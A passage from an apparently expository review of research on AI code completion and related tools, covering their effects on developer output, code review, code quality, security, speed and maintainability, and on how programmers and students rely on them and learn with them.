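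Demirer and colleagues checked how much AI use their public data captures, but only for unattended agents in November 2025, not for autocomplete. The data captured 24% of the agents' users, and about 73% of those users' agent activity was public.

#### Longer code counted as more output

Line counts can rise simply because a tool writes longer code. The researchers argue that this doesn't apply to autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. But programmers sometimes accept more code than they need. Some participants in the recorded sessions accepted whole blocks and then deleted most of the code in them. If they had committed the code before the deletions, both the additions and the deletions would have counted.

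Completion can't have written most of the extra lines. If it had, it would have supplied about 70% of all the lines its users changed, whereas Google's tool supplied about 3% of new characters in 2022. The line counts must include a lot of material that nobody typed. Before signing up, subscribers changed an average of 42,468 lines a week, about 20 times the median. Nobody writes that much by hand, but a developer can easily add it by copying a library or a data file into a project. The 228% increase is therefore the least informative number in the study, even though the stage-by-stage model starts from it.

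Wordy code inflates the number of commits and pull requests less than it inflates the number of lines. Developers could make more commits and pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, but the average number of lines per commit didn't fall after people adopted AI tools, so splitting probably doesn't explain the increase.

#### What counts as a release

For each week, the researchers took all the repositories a developer had committed to in the past 12 weeks and counted how many published a release that week. This release figure doesn't measure how many releases the developer made, because another member of the project may have written most of the new version.

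The number of repositories with a new release also goes up when a developer works on more projects. Copilot users worked on 14% more repositories, so that number could rise by 10% even if no project released anything sooner.

The estimate also covers only the quarter of subscribers whose projects had a release in the 11 weeks before they signed up. These developers were probably more active than average, and active developers gained less at the commit stage too. Part of the drop from 36% for commits to 10% for releases may therefore come from measuring a different group of developers.

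### Code review in 718 firms

Company records can show whether human work delays the extra code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work, and included private code, task lists and calendars.

The researchers compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Their method relies on the timing being more or less accidental. They argue that it often is, because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others.

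They separated coding agents from what they call assistants, which suggest code in the editor or answer questions in a chat window. The results for assistants are therefore about completion with chat, not completion alone:

| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%* | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%* | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small increase* | Small increase* |

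\* Not statistically significant.

These effects are much smaller than those in the GitHub study, partly because Chen and Stratton measured the effect on whole firms, including developers who didn't use the tool.

To measure output, the researchers counted the tasks that firms marked as finished in Jira, a program for managing work. Firms normally do this once the code is in use. The researchers also counted "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly with either kind of tool, and for agents they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether firms were finishing the same number of tasks but making each one bigger, they predicted how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

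With agents, the delay seems to come from code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This is direct evidence of the kind of bottleneck described in the stage-by-stage model. Quality also seems to be part of the problem, because reviewers have more changes to handle and each one takes more work.

The researchers report this bottleneck for agents, not for assistants, and the other studies show little sign of one with completion. The Microsoft trial, for example, found no clear change in review comments or merge times. That makes sense if completion adds only 5% or 10% more pull requests, which reviewers can probably absorb. The stage-by-stage model attributes the completion results to a shortage of human effort, but the best direct evidence of such a shortage comes from agents.

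Even published software may not find users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. The growth began in 2024, before coding agents were common, and the researchers suggest that autocomplete may have contributed because extensions are fairly simple programs. But total installs of new extensions didn't rise, and the share with fewer than 10 downloads in their first three months grew from 18% to 31% during 2025. Counts for a whole marketplace can't show which tool, if any, caused the growth.

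### More coding, less project management

Extra code may also change how developers divide their attention. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied maintainers, the people who run open-source projects. Besides writing code, they answer questions, sort through bug reports and review other people's contributions, and many would like to spend more of their time coding.

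When GitHub released Copilot in June 2022, it gave free access to maintainers who ranked high enough on an internal list. Maintainers just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be very similar, so comparing them comes close to a randomized experiment. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It deals with busy spells much better than matching does, because developers couldn't choose which side of the cutoff they were on. Those who missed out could still pay for Copilot, but those with free access used it more.

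The researchers started with 187,489 developers and followed their public activity for two years. Copilot was only a completion tool at first, but it gained a chat window during the second year, so the results for the full two years don't isolate the effects of completion. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the study, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), the strongest effects appeared in the first year.

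With free access to Copilot, coding's share of maintainers' activity rose by 5.4% and project management's fell by 10%. They also worked more alone and less with others, and tried more new projects and programming languages. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that people asked Copilot for help instead of asking each other.

These are shares of recorded actions, not of working hours, and a share can fall without anyone doing less. Suppose a maintainer takes 100 actions a week, 65 of them coding and 35 project management. If Copilot raises the coding actions to 76 and nothing else changes, coding's share rises from 65% to 68.5%, an increase of about 5%. Project management's share falls from 35% to 31.5%, a decrease of 10%. The reported changes could therefore come entirely from additional coding.

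Either way, the result matters for the stage-by-stage model, which assumes that human effort at the later stages stays the same. At best, these maintainers gave the same attention to more code. If they actually did less reviewing and organizing, the later stages would have become more of a bottleneck, although the shift could also mean they had fewer questions to answer.

### Estimating how much code AI wrote

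The studies so far record who had a tool, but not how much they used it. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, tried to measure use from the code by training a classifier to tell whether a person or a language model had written a Python function.

The human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before language models could write useful code. To get comparable AI examples, the researchers had one model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. The paired functions therefore did similar jobs and differed mainly in who wrote them. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

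The researchers then applied the classifier to 5 million functions by about 160,000 developers, written between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. The classifier can't distinguish completion from chat, so this figure covers all AI tools. It also works on whole functions, so it may well miss the most common use of completion, finishing a line in a function the programmer is writing.

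Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing each developer's commits in quarters when AI wrote more of their code with quarters when it wrote less, adjusting for changes that affected all developers. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. If the relationship were linear, a developer who used AI for every function would make only about 12% more commits.

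The true effect is probably larger, because the classifier makes mistakes, and random errors in measuring AI use make its link to output look weaker. The researchers' estimates rose substantially when they corrected for this. They also calculated that the gains in earlier experiments would imply an increase of 6% to 16% at the same level of use. But their method doesn't rule out that busy periods explain part of the link, since developers may use more AI in months when they have more to do.

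The studies disagree about who gains most. In this one, experienced developers accounted for the whole gain, making 6.2% more commits at 29% AI use. Newer developers used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced, but showed no significant gain. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger shifts towards coding among less able maintainers, and Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers.

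Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. Daniotti and colleagues measured experience by years on GitHub, but a developer with ten years' experience may commit only once a month. Hoffmann and colleagues compared only prominent maintainers, so their "less able" group would count as experienced almost anywhere else. The same increase is also a larger percentage for people who start from a low base, such as the least active quarter of Copilot users.

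## Tests of code quality and security

Counts of commits and releases treat good and bad code alike, so they can't show whether model completion helps programmers write better programs. "Better" also has several meanings. The `median` function from earlier can be good or bad in at least four ways:

| Quality | What it would mean for `median` | How researchers usually test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 | Run automatic tests |
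| Secure | A stranger can't crash a website by sending it an empty list | Look for known kinds of weakness |
| Fast to run | It sorts the list once, not once for every item | Time it on large inputs |
| Easy to change | Another programmer can make it skip missing values without rewriting it | Ask someone to extend it, or count features that tend to cause trouble |

A program can do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. Code that passes every test may still have security flaws, and the fastest version of a program is often the hardest to read.

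### Does the code work?

The company trials gave only indirect and mixed evidence on correctness, from builds and reviewers' approvals. GitHub tested correctness directly in a trial published in November 2024. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with Copilot or without AI tools. Each had to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews, and GitHub ran ten automatic tests on each program. It received 202 valid programs, 104 from developers with Copilot and 98 from those without it.

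Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests (*p* < 0.01). Other participants then reviewed the programs without knowing who had used Copilot:

| Average per program | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| "Code errors" | 4.63 | 5.35 |
| Lines of code | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Lines per "code error" | 18.2 | 16.0 |

Reviewers also rated the Copilot group's code 2% to 4% higher for being readable, reliable, maintainable and concise, and were 5% more likely to approve it. GitHub's "code errors" are problems such as unclear names, long lines, missing documentation and repeated code, which make a program harder to change but don't stop it from working. The groups differed by less than one such problem per program.

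Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* reports Dan Cîmpianu's criticism of the trial. Cîmpianu, a developer in Romania who admits to a bias against AI hype, objects that the task was simple and repetitive, and that Copilot's training data probably covered it well. He also points out that GitHub said at least ten people reviewed each program, which would take 2,020 reviews, but counted only 1,293, or about six per program.

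The post also describes the reviewers as the 25 developers whose code passed all ten tests, which is puzzling. If only 25 people had passed, a 53% difference would mean roughly 15 passes with Copilot and 10 without. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, which doesn't fit the reported *p*-value. Presumably more people passed and only 25 of them wrote reviews. Copilot users were probably overrepresented among the reviewers, since they passed more often, and people may prefer code that looks like their own.

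GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in the result. It corrected the post after publication, removing an invalid program and replacing a chart. It reported that the findings remained significant. Computing's article includes no reply to Cîmpianu. GitHub's *Quality is key* later repeated the findings but gave the advantage in code review as over 10%, not 5%.

The random assignment and the automatic tests make the result on correctness more convincing than the small differences in the reviews. But the post doesn't say whether participants could use Copilot's chat, which was part of the product by then, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from completion.

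*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) tested completion alone. The researchers asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Everyone used the same web-based editor for up to two weeks, and a random half also got ghost text from a Codex model. That half completed slightly more functions and passed slightly more tests, but neither difference was statistically significant.

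### Is the code secure?

In the first security tests, researchers gave Copilot the beginning of a program and checked how it continued, with no programmers involved. Sandoval and colleagues report that about 40% of its suggestions had security bugs in situations prone to them, but that another study found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of answers to ordinary exercises. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found 27.3% of suggestions insecure, down from 36.5%.

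People also write insecure code, so these rates need to be compared with human rates. *Measuring the Runtime Performance of C++ Code Written by Humans* (Erhabor, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that gave Copilot the same situations in which developers had introduced weaknesses into real C and C++ programs. Copilot repeated some of the weaknesses but did better than the developers in most cases. The comparison favored Copilot, because the researchers had picked cases where people had failed.

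Programmers can also reject or repair a bad suggestion, or make it worse. Two experiments included them and reached different conclusions. One was *Lost at C*, and the other was by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*:

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students (33 with AI, 14 without) | 58, nearly all students (29 in each group) |
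| Languages | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
| Tasks | Five short, separate problems | One program with 11 functions to write |
| Interface | A separate panel: type a request, then copy the answer | Ghost text of up to 64 tokens at the cursor |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Measure | Share of solutions that were secure | Security bugs per line of code |
| Conclusion | AI users wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks | AI users wrote at most 10% more severe bugs per line |

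#### Less secure answers from a panel

Perry and colleagues let both groups search the web. These are the shares of participants whose solutions had no security mistakes:

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files, but only in one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
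| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, the model often pasted the student's name straight into the database command. An attacker could then enter a command instead of a name and change or delete the data. In the folder task, the model often checked only that the file path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. Both programs work normally for an honest user, so a simple test wouldn't reveal the problem.

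The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only 14 people worked without AI. After the researchers adjusted for programming experience, security courses and student status, the odds of a secure solution across all tasks were nearly 50% lower with AI, but this difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). No single task showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

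One of the paper's simpler comparisons also looks doubtful. According to the text, 36% of people with AI left the database open to this attack, compared with 7% of those without. But the table gives 21% for the group without AI, and only 21% fits the other figures for that task. With so few people, a gap between 36% and 21% could easily be due to chance.

#### Similar bug rates with ghost text

Sandoval and colleagues tested whether completion made code much less secure. If *μ* is the average number of severe bugs per line, they wanted evidence that

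*μ*(with completion) < 1.1 × *μ*(without completion)

The researchers chose the 10% margin, following a common practice in medical trials. They counted a bug as severe if its type was on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous. Three of them read all the code together without knowing who had used completion, which took 66 hours of work in total.

Students with completion averaged up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line. The test against the 10% margin was significant for functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04) but not for those that also passed the basic tests (*p* = 0.06).

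The total number of bugs can also increase even if the number per line does not. Students with completion wrote 13.5% more code, partly because they finished more functions. If they also had 10% more severe bugs per line, the limit of the margin, their programs would contain about 25% more severe bugs in total (1.10 × 1.135 = 1.25).

The researchers traced each bug in the completion group to its source. Students had written 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs. Most of the remaining code and bugs came from suggestions, so the suggested code and the students' own code had bugs at about the same rate.

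But a completion model can also spread a mistake. In one common bug, a student's program stored the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name. If another part of the program later released that memory, the address no longer pointed to the name. Of the 24 students who ended up with this bug, 17 saw it in a suggestion before it appeared in their file. For most of the other seven, the model suggested the bug after it was already in the file. The prompt included the student's existing code, so the model tended to copy mistakes from that code.

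#### Why the conclusions differ

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing the safe way to do something, and people without AI could find it while searching the web. The shopping list task depended on careful memory handling, which students often got wrong with or without AI. Perry and colleagues' only C task also showed no clear difference in security, although people with AI more often forgot that a very large number might not fit in the space available.

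The interface may matter too, because someone who copies a complete answer from a panel has less reason to think through the problem than someone who gets a few lines at a time in a function they are already writing. In Perry and colleagues' AI group, 87% of the secure solutions involved substantial edits to the model's code. But neither experiment compared the two interfaces on the same tasks, so this explanation is untested.

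Both experiments used versions of Codex. Newer models may well write more secure code, so the rates in these experiments are a poor guide to current tools.

A model can also invent the names of software packages, which creates a risk that name completion can't. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* describes how the security researcher Lanyado found AI assistants doing this. Anyone can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, and developers who trust the suggestion will install it.

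### Does the code run fast?

Erhabor and colleagues asked 32 people with experience in systems programming to solve two problems in C++, one with Copilot and one without. Most were graduate students, and a quarter were professionals or contributors to open-source systems. The paper describes Copilot as a tool that suggests code in response to code or comments in the file, so the study tested completion. Each problem had several correct solutions that differed only in how fast they ran.

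In the first problem, the program had to read many short records from three large files. The simplest solution opens and closes a file for every record. It is faster to open each file once, and faster still to sort the requests first so that the program reads each file from start to end.

In the second, several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) had to change every item in two long lists. If four threads take turns, so that the first changes items 1, 5 and 9 and the second changes items 2, 6 and 10, they keep changing neighboring items. A processor handles memory in small blocks, and whenever one thread changes an item, the other threads' copies of the block containing it become out of date. Giving each thread its own section of each list avoids most of this.

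On average, programs written without Copilot ran 26% faster on the first problem and 15% faster on the second, and the researchers report that the difference was statistically significant. The researchers' own best solutions were up to six times as fast as the average program written with Copilot, so most people could have written much faster programs with or without it.

The researchers found that Copilot's suggestions tended to steer people towards slower code. That makes sense because a language model tends to produce common code, and most published code doesn't need to be especially fast. A slow solution also passes the same tests, so nothing prompts the programmer to reconsider it.

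But only 16 people solved each problem with Copilot, and the researchers chose problems where an obvious solution is slow. In most programs, a difference like this would affect only a small part of the running time. The experiment also used models from 2023 or earlier.

### Can other people change the code?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily developers could change code that others had written with or without AI. First, 76 developers added a feature to a Java website for recipes, about half of them using AI. Then 75 other developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

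The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code.

This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for at least 128 people in the second stage. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They also found no clear effect of the first developer's skill in Java, although code by advanced developers is presumably easier to extend than code by beginners. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates.

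The random assignment also covered only the second stage. In the first stage, participants worked the way they preferred, so the AI group consisted of people who liked AI tools. That group also had more beginners in Java, and the difference in skill could have hidden an effect of the tools. The AI group's median time on the first task was 31% lower, but differences between the groups could have affected that result too.

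Of the AI group's 39 programs, 21 involved Copilot, 13 ChatGPT and 9 Cursor, and some involved more than one. One participant left most of the work to an agent. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of completion.

Four people with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The longest program had 10,788 new lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. Yet it had one of the highest scores on CodeHealth. This measure lowers a file's score for "code smells", which are features that often make code hard to change, such as deeply nested loops. A program's score is the average over its files, so it doesn't reflect the extra work of maintaining more code. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where the lead author works.

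#### What a maintainability score measures

A later experiment seems to contradict the finding of no difference. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), 20 students each solved four Python tasks, two with a language model and two without. On a maintainability index where higher is better, code from the sessions with the model averaged 76.1, and code from the sessions without it averaged 86.0.

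This experiment tested only chat. The researchers turned off Copilot's inline completion because in trial runs it often suggested a complete or nearly complete solution before people had time to think. Participants without the model couldn't search the web or read documentation either, so they had less help than most programmers at work.

The index also rewards short code, and people without the model often didn't finish. Only 19 of their 40 solutions ran, compared with 35 of 40 with the model. The average solution had 46 lines without the model and 75 with it. Radon, the program that calculated the index, scales it to 100 and subtracts

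(100/171) × 16.2 × ln(number of lines)

along with amounts for other features. Going from 46 lines to 75 therefore costs nearly 5 points, about half of the gap. Saghi and colleagues themselves caution that nobody extended the code, so the effect on later work remains an open question.

Counting code smells has similar limits. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) had four older models write Java programs without a programmer's help. The code had 63% more smells on average than reference solutions, and the increase was larger for complex tasks. But the reference solutions came from textbooks and highly rated answers on a programming website, which are probably cleaner than most code written at work.

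A 2026 study tested five completion tools, including Copilot and Tabnine, on 2,613 programming exercises. In the languages that require declared types, nearly all the suggestions had code smells, averaging 1.3 to 1.5 per suggestion. That figure alone can't show whether the tools write worse code than people do. Two people checked a sample of the problems that the detection software had flagged, and only 63% were confirmed by both.

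### Quality across whole projects

Bad code may take months to cause trouble, which a short experiment can't capture. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) therefore followed 806 projects on GitHub that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of adopting it.

In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30%, and code complexity, which grows with the number of branches and loops, rose by 41%. This decline in quality lasted, and the researchers' model of the changes over time suggests that it then slowed the projects down.

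More code brings more warnings, so part of that increase may come from the projects getting larger. But complexity rose even after the researchers adjusted for how fast each project was growing. As with Copilot subscribers, busy periods could also explain part of the increase.

The study can't separate the effects of completion from those of Cursor's other features. The researchers identified projects that had adopted Cursor by looking for a settings file that gives instructions to its AI. Cursor introduced these files in mid-2024, at about the same time as a chat feature that could edit several files at once. It added an agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. The main results were similar for projects that adopted Cursor before and after the agent arrived, but users in both groups could also use chat and completion.

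The comparison projects probably also contained some code from older AI tools, so the results come closer to measuring what Cursor's newer features add to completion than what completion adds to ordinary programming.

GitClear (2024) covered much more code, 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. A later edition extended the data to 211 million lines, through the end of 2024. According to Ghosh Paul and colleagues, it found more duplicated code and other signs of declining quality, which it linked to the spread of AI tools. Duplication matters because a programmer who fixes a fault in one copy may not know about the others.

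Model completion could plausibly cause some of this. If a project already has a `median` function, name completion helps a programmer find and call it, but a language model without that file in its prompt may write a second one. However, GitClear's trend covers all the code in its sample, whether it came from completion, chat, agents or people, and many other things changed between 2020 and 2024. GitClear also sells code analytics, so it benefits from worries about code quality, as GitHub benefits from favorable results.

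### What is established about completion alone

Of the experiments with programmers in this section, only *Lost at C* and the C++ study clearly tested completion by itself. Both used early models, and most of their participants were students.

The tests support two fairly narrow findings. In low-level C code, completion didn't greatly increase the number of severe security bugs per line. In C++ tasks where the obvious solution was slow, people using completion wrote slower programs. Completion may also make code somewhat more likely to work, but the clearest evidence comes from GitHub's trial, where chat may have contributed to the result.

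Researchers do not yet know how completion alone affects other people's ability to change the code. A useful experiment would randomly assign programmers to write the original code with name completion only or with model completion as well, then repeat the second stage of *Echoes of AI* with more people.

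## Reliance, learning and what programmers report

A programmer can use completion all day without relying on it. Someone might accept a hundred suggestions, check every one and work just as well when the network is down. Reliance can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

| Sense of reliance | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Accepting code without adequate checking | Plant mistakes in the suggestions and count how many the programmer lets through |
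| Working worse when the tool is gone | Take the tool away and compare its former users with people who never had it |
| Failing to learn what the tool supplies | Let some people use the tool and others not, then test what both groups know |

How often someone uses the tool measures none of these. An expert who has written the same loop for ten years loses little by letting a tool type it, but a beginner who accepts one function body a week might fail all three tests.

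### Students led along by suggestions

In April 2022, when Copilot only offered completion, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) watched 19 beginners use it for the first time. The students in *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* were finishing an introductory C++ course. They had 30 minutes to write a program that reads a board from the game Minesweeper and counts the mines around each empty square.

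Thirteen of the 19 accepted a suggestion at least once and then deleted it without editing it. This is a form of checking, but it happens after the suggestion is accepted. When Hutchison and colleagues offered students one line at a time, only 19 of 55 deleted a suggestion this way, perhaps because a single line is easier to judge before accepting it.

Some students had more serious trouble. They accepted a suggestion, adapted it, deleted it and moved on to the next one without a plan of their own. The researchers call this drifting. One student accepted many suggestions that couldn't have solved the problem, yet said Copilot seemed to be "generating what I'm thinking". Another seemed to expect Copilot to check the program for mistakes. But three students said a suggestion had taught them something, such as how to use a two-dimensional array, which the course hadn't covered.

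People might drift only because the tool is new to them. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) studied 21 students from a later class who had used Copilot since the first day of the course and whose professor had often pointed out its mistakes. The students had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. They could use both Copilot and ChatGPT, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

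All but one of the 21 students finished the problem with AI tools available. In an earlier study of the same problem, before such tools existed, 11 of 31 students ran out of time. Eleven of the 21 students showed none of the difficulties the researchers were looking for and took 12 minutes on average. The other ten had difficulties such as solving the wrong problem or sticking with a solution that couldn't work, and they took nearly 23 minutes.

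Copilot itself caused some of this trouble. One student wrote a comment describing the task, and Copilot suggested five numbered variables. The student deleted the fifth, guessed that the program would always receive four numbers, and wrote nearly the same code four times. The program passed 1 of 25 tests.

Students who already had a plan did much better. The fastest named three variables `num`, `pos` and `neg`, and Copilot suggested the right loop. The student read it, compared it with the task, accepted it and finished in five minutes. Another ignored 18 of 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. Students with higher course grades generally finished sooner (correlation −0.73).

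Students who struggled accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, and the others accepted about a quarter. But the acceptance rate is a poor way to identify who needs help, because the fastest student accepted 33%, and four of the ten who struggled accepted 22% or less.

The researchers believe that most of the ten finished with an "illusion of competence". They base this on interviews and observation, not on a later test without AI. All ten also turned to ChatGPT when they were stuck. The study is therefore better evidence that completion can mislead beginners than that it gets them to answers they don't understand.

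### Planted mistakes

To test directly whether students checked suggestions, Hutchison and colleagues had their completion tool suggest some lines that didn't fit what the student was writing. For example, a student who needed `count++`, which raises a counter by one, might see `count--`, which lowers it. Students failed the check if they accepted such a line and didn't immediately edit or delete it.

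The strong link between accepting suggestions with Tab and missing the planted ones (a rank correlation of 0.73) is partly built into the measure, because someone who presses Tab at every suggestion will accept the planted ones too. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that heavy users are careless than it first appears.

Comparing each student's acceptance rates for good and bad lines would be more informative. A student who accepts 60% of both can't be telling them apart, while one who accepts 60% of the good lines and 5% of the planted bad ones uses the tool heavily and checks it well. The reported correlations don't distinguish these two cases.

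Failing the checks was only weakly correlated (−0.17) with the number of tests the finished program passed. Students ran their code about 15 times on average and could see which of the 26 tests failed, so they had a second chance to catch a bad line. Programmers often don't get that second chance with security flaws, because ordinary tests can miss them.

### Taking the tool away

The best evidence on what happens when the AI tool is taken away comes from a study of children. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) spent three weeks teaching Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. They paired learners with similar scores on a first test and randomly gave one learner in each pair a code generator based on Codex.

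Learners described what they wanted in a text box and pressed a button to get code in the editor, rather than receiving inline completions. Both groups had ordinary autocomplete, so the comparison still shows what a language model added to name completion.

Each of the 45 exercises had two parts. Learners first wrote a program, with Codex if they had it, and then changed a working version by hand. Afterwards, both groups took tests without Codex or the documentation:

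| Average score | Trained with Codex | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code during training, with Codex available to one group | 80% | 44% |
| Writing code the day after training | 61% | 63% |
| Changing code the day after training | 60% | 59% |
| Writing code a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing code a week later | 48% | 35% |

During training, the Codex group also needed much less time per program (210 seconds against 361). Without Codex, the group lost its advantage but did no worse than the others. None of the differences in the four lower rows is statistically significant.

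The Codex group's drop from 80% to 61% doesn't necessarily mean dependence or lost skill, because the 80% included Codex's own work. The better comparison is with people who learned without Codex, and this study found no harm by that comparison. It could have missed some, because the interval for the next-day difference in writing code runs from about 17 points worse to 13 points better.

The exercises may also have protected the learners from the effects of relying on Codex. They submitted its code unchanged in about half of the programs they wrote with its help, but they then had to modify a program themselves, and instructors sent back wrong answers with feedback. Programmers who use completion at work don't have to do a follow-up exercise.

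As in the C++ class, the stronger learners seemed to benefit most. Among those who had scored well on the first test, the Codex group averaged 86% for writing code a week later, against 63% for the group without it. Among the weaker learners, the Codex group averaged 34% and the other group 36%. Each of these four groups had fewer than 20 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone designs a course based on it.

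Most of the evidence on professionals is about whether they are willing to work without AI. The developers who turned down METR's second trial preferred to work with it, but they might still work as well without it as they did before they had it.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning in adults who could already program. They randomly assigned 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, to do two short tasks with or without a chat assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the participants had used it before. Both groups could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

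Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Tamkin works at Anthropic, and the company's fellowship program supported the study. Anthropic sells AI models for programming, so it had no obvious interest in finding that AI users scored lower.

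The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. A likely reason is that people without AI had more practice at it. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Several errors common in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them meant learning material that the quiz covered.

An earlier pilot with 20 people found a clear time saving. Participants without AI often got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main trial, and the saving shrank. Much of the assistant's advantage may therefore have come from reducing the need to look things up.

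People used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six habits:

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
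| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People with the first three habits scored close to or above the group without AI, which scored 67%. They all tried to understand the code. Typing it out didn't seem to help, since people who copied the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

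The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people chose their own habits. Someone who already partly understands Trio, for example, can more easily ask a good question about it. Researchers would have to assign the habits at random to find out whether they protect learning.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand over the work, but he disputes the finding on speed. About half of the AI group retyped some or all of the generated code, and he calculates that the rest were 25% faster. This is a fair point about how people would work with a better interface, and completion removes the need to retype. But excluding the retypers undoes the random assignment, because they may already have been slower or more careful.

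Goedecke also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If a programmer with AI learns 75% as much per task, the figure he uses as an example, they would need to do a third more tasks to keep up. In this trial the AI group scored about three-quarters as high on the quiz, but saving two minutes out of roughly 23 leaves time for only about a tenth more tasks. The comparison is rough, because a quiz score doesn't measure how much someone has learned in total, but it suggests that the extra tasks wouldn't have made up the difference.

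#### Would completion be better or worse than chat?

Neither the Codex study nor the Trio trial tested inline completion. Shen and Tamkin expect autocomplete to harm learning more than chat does, because the programmer doesn't have to put a question into words. Some of their participants spent minutes rereading the instructions and rewording a request, which may have taught them something.

In daily use, however, completion mostly finishes single lines, so the programmer still decides what the function does and in what order, whereas a chat assistant can do the whole task. Name completion helped people learn an unfamiliar library, so suggestions in the editor don't in themselves prevent learning. But a list of names that exist in the library leaves the programmer much more to work out than a finished function body does.

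In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied conditions closer to ordinary editor use, though they tested Copilot as a whole. They asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, the first without Copilot and the second with it. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the code.

With Copilot, participants worked faster and passed more tests, but they understood the code no better (*p* = 0.59). Everyone did the Copilot task second, after spending time in the same application. That familiarity should have raised their comprehension scores, so Copilot may have somewhat reduced their understanding. The study had 15 participants and used different questions for each task, so it can't establish whether Copilot had this effect.

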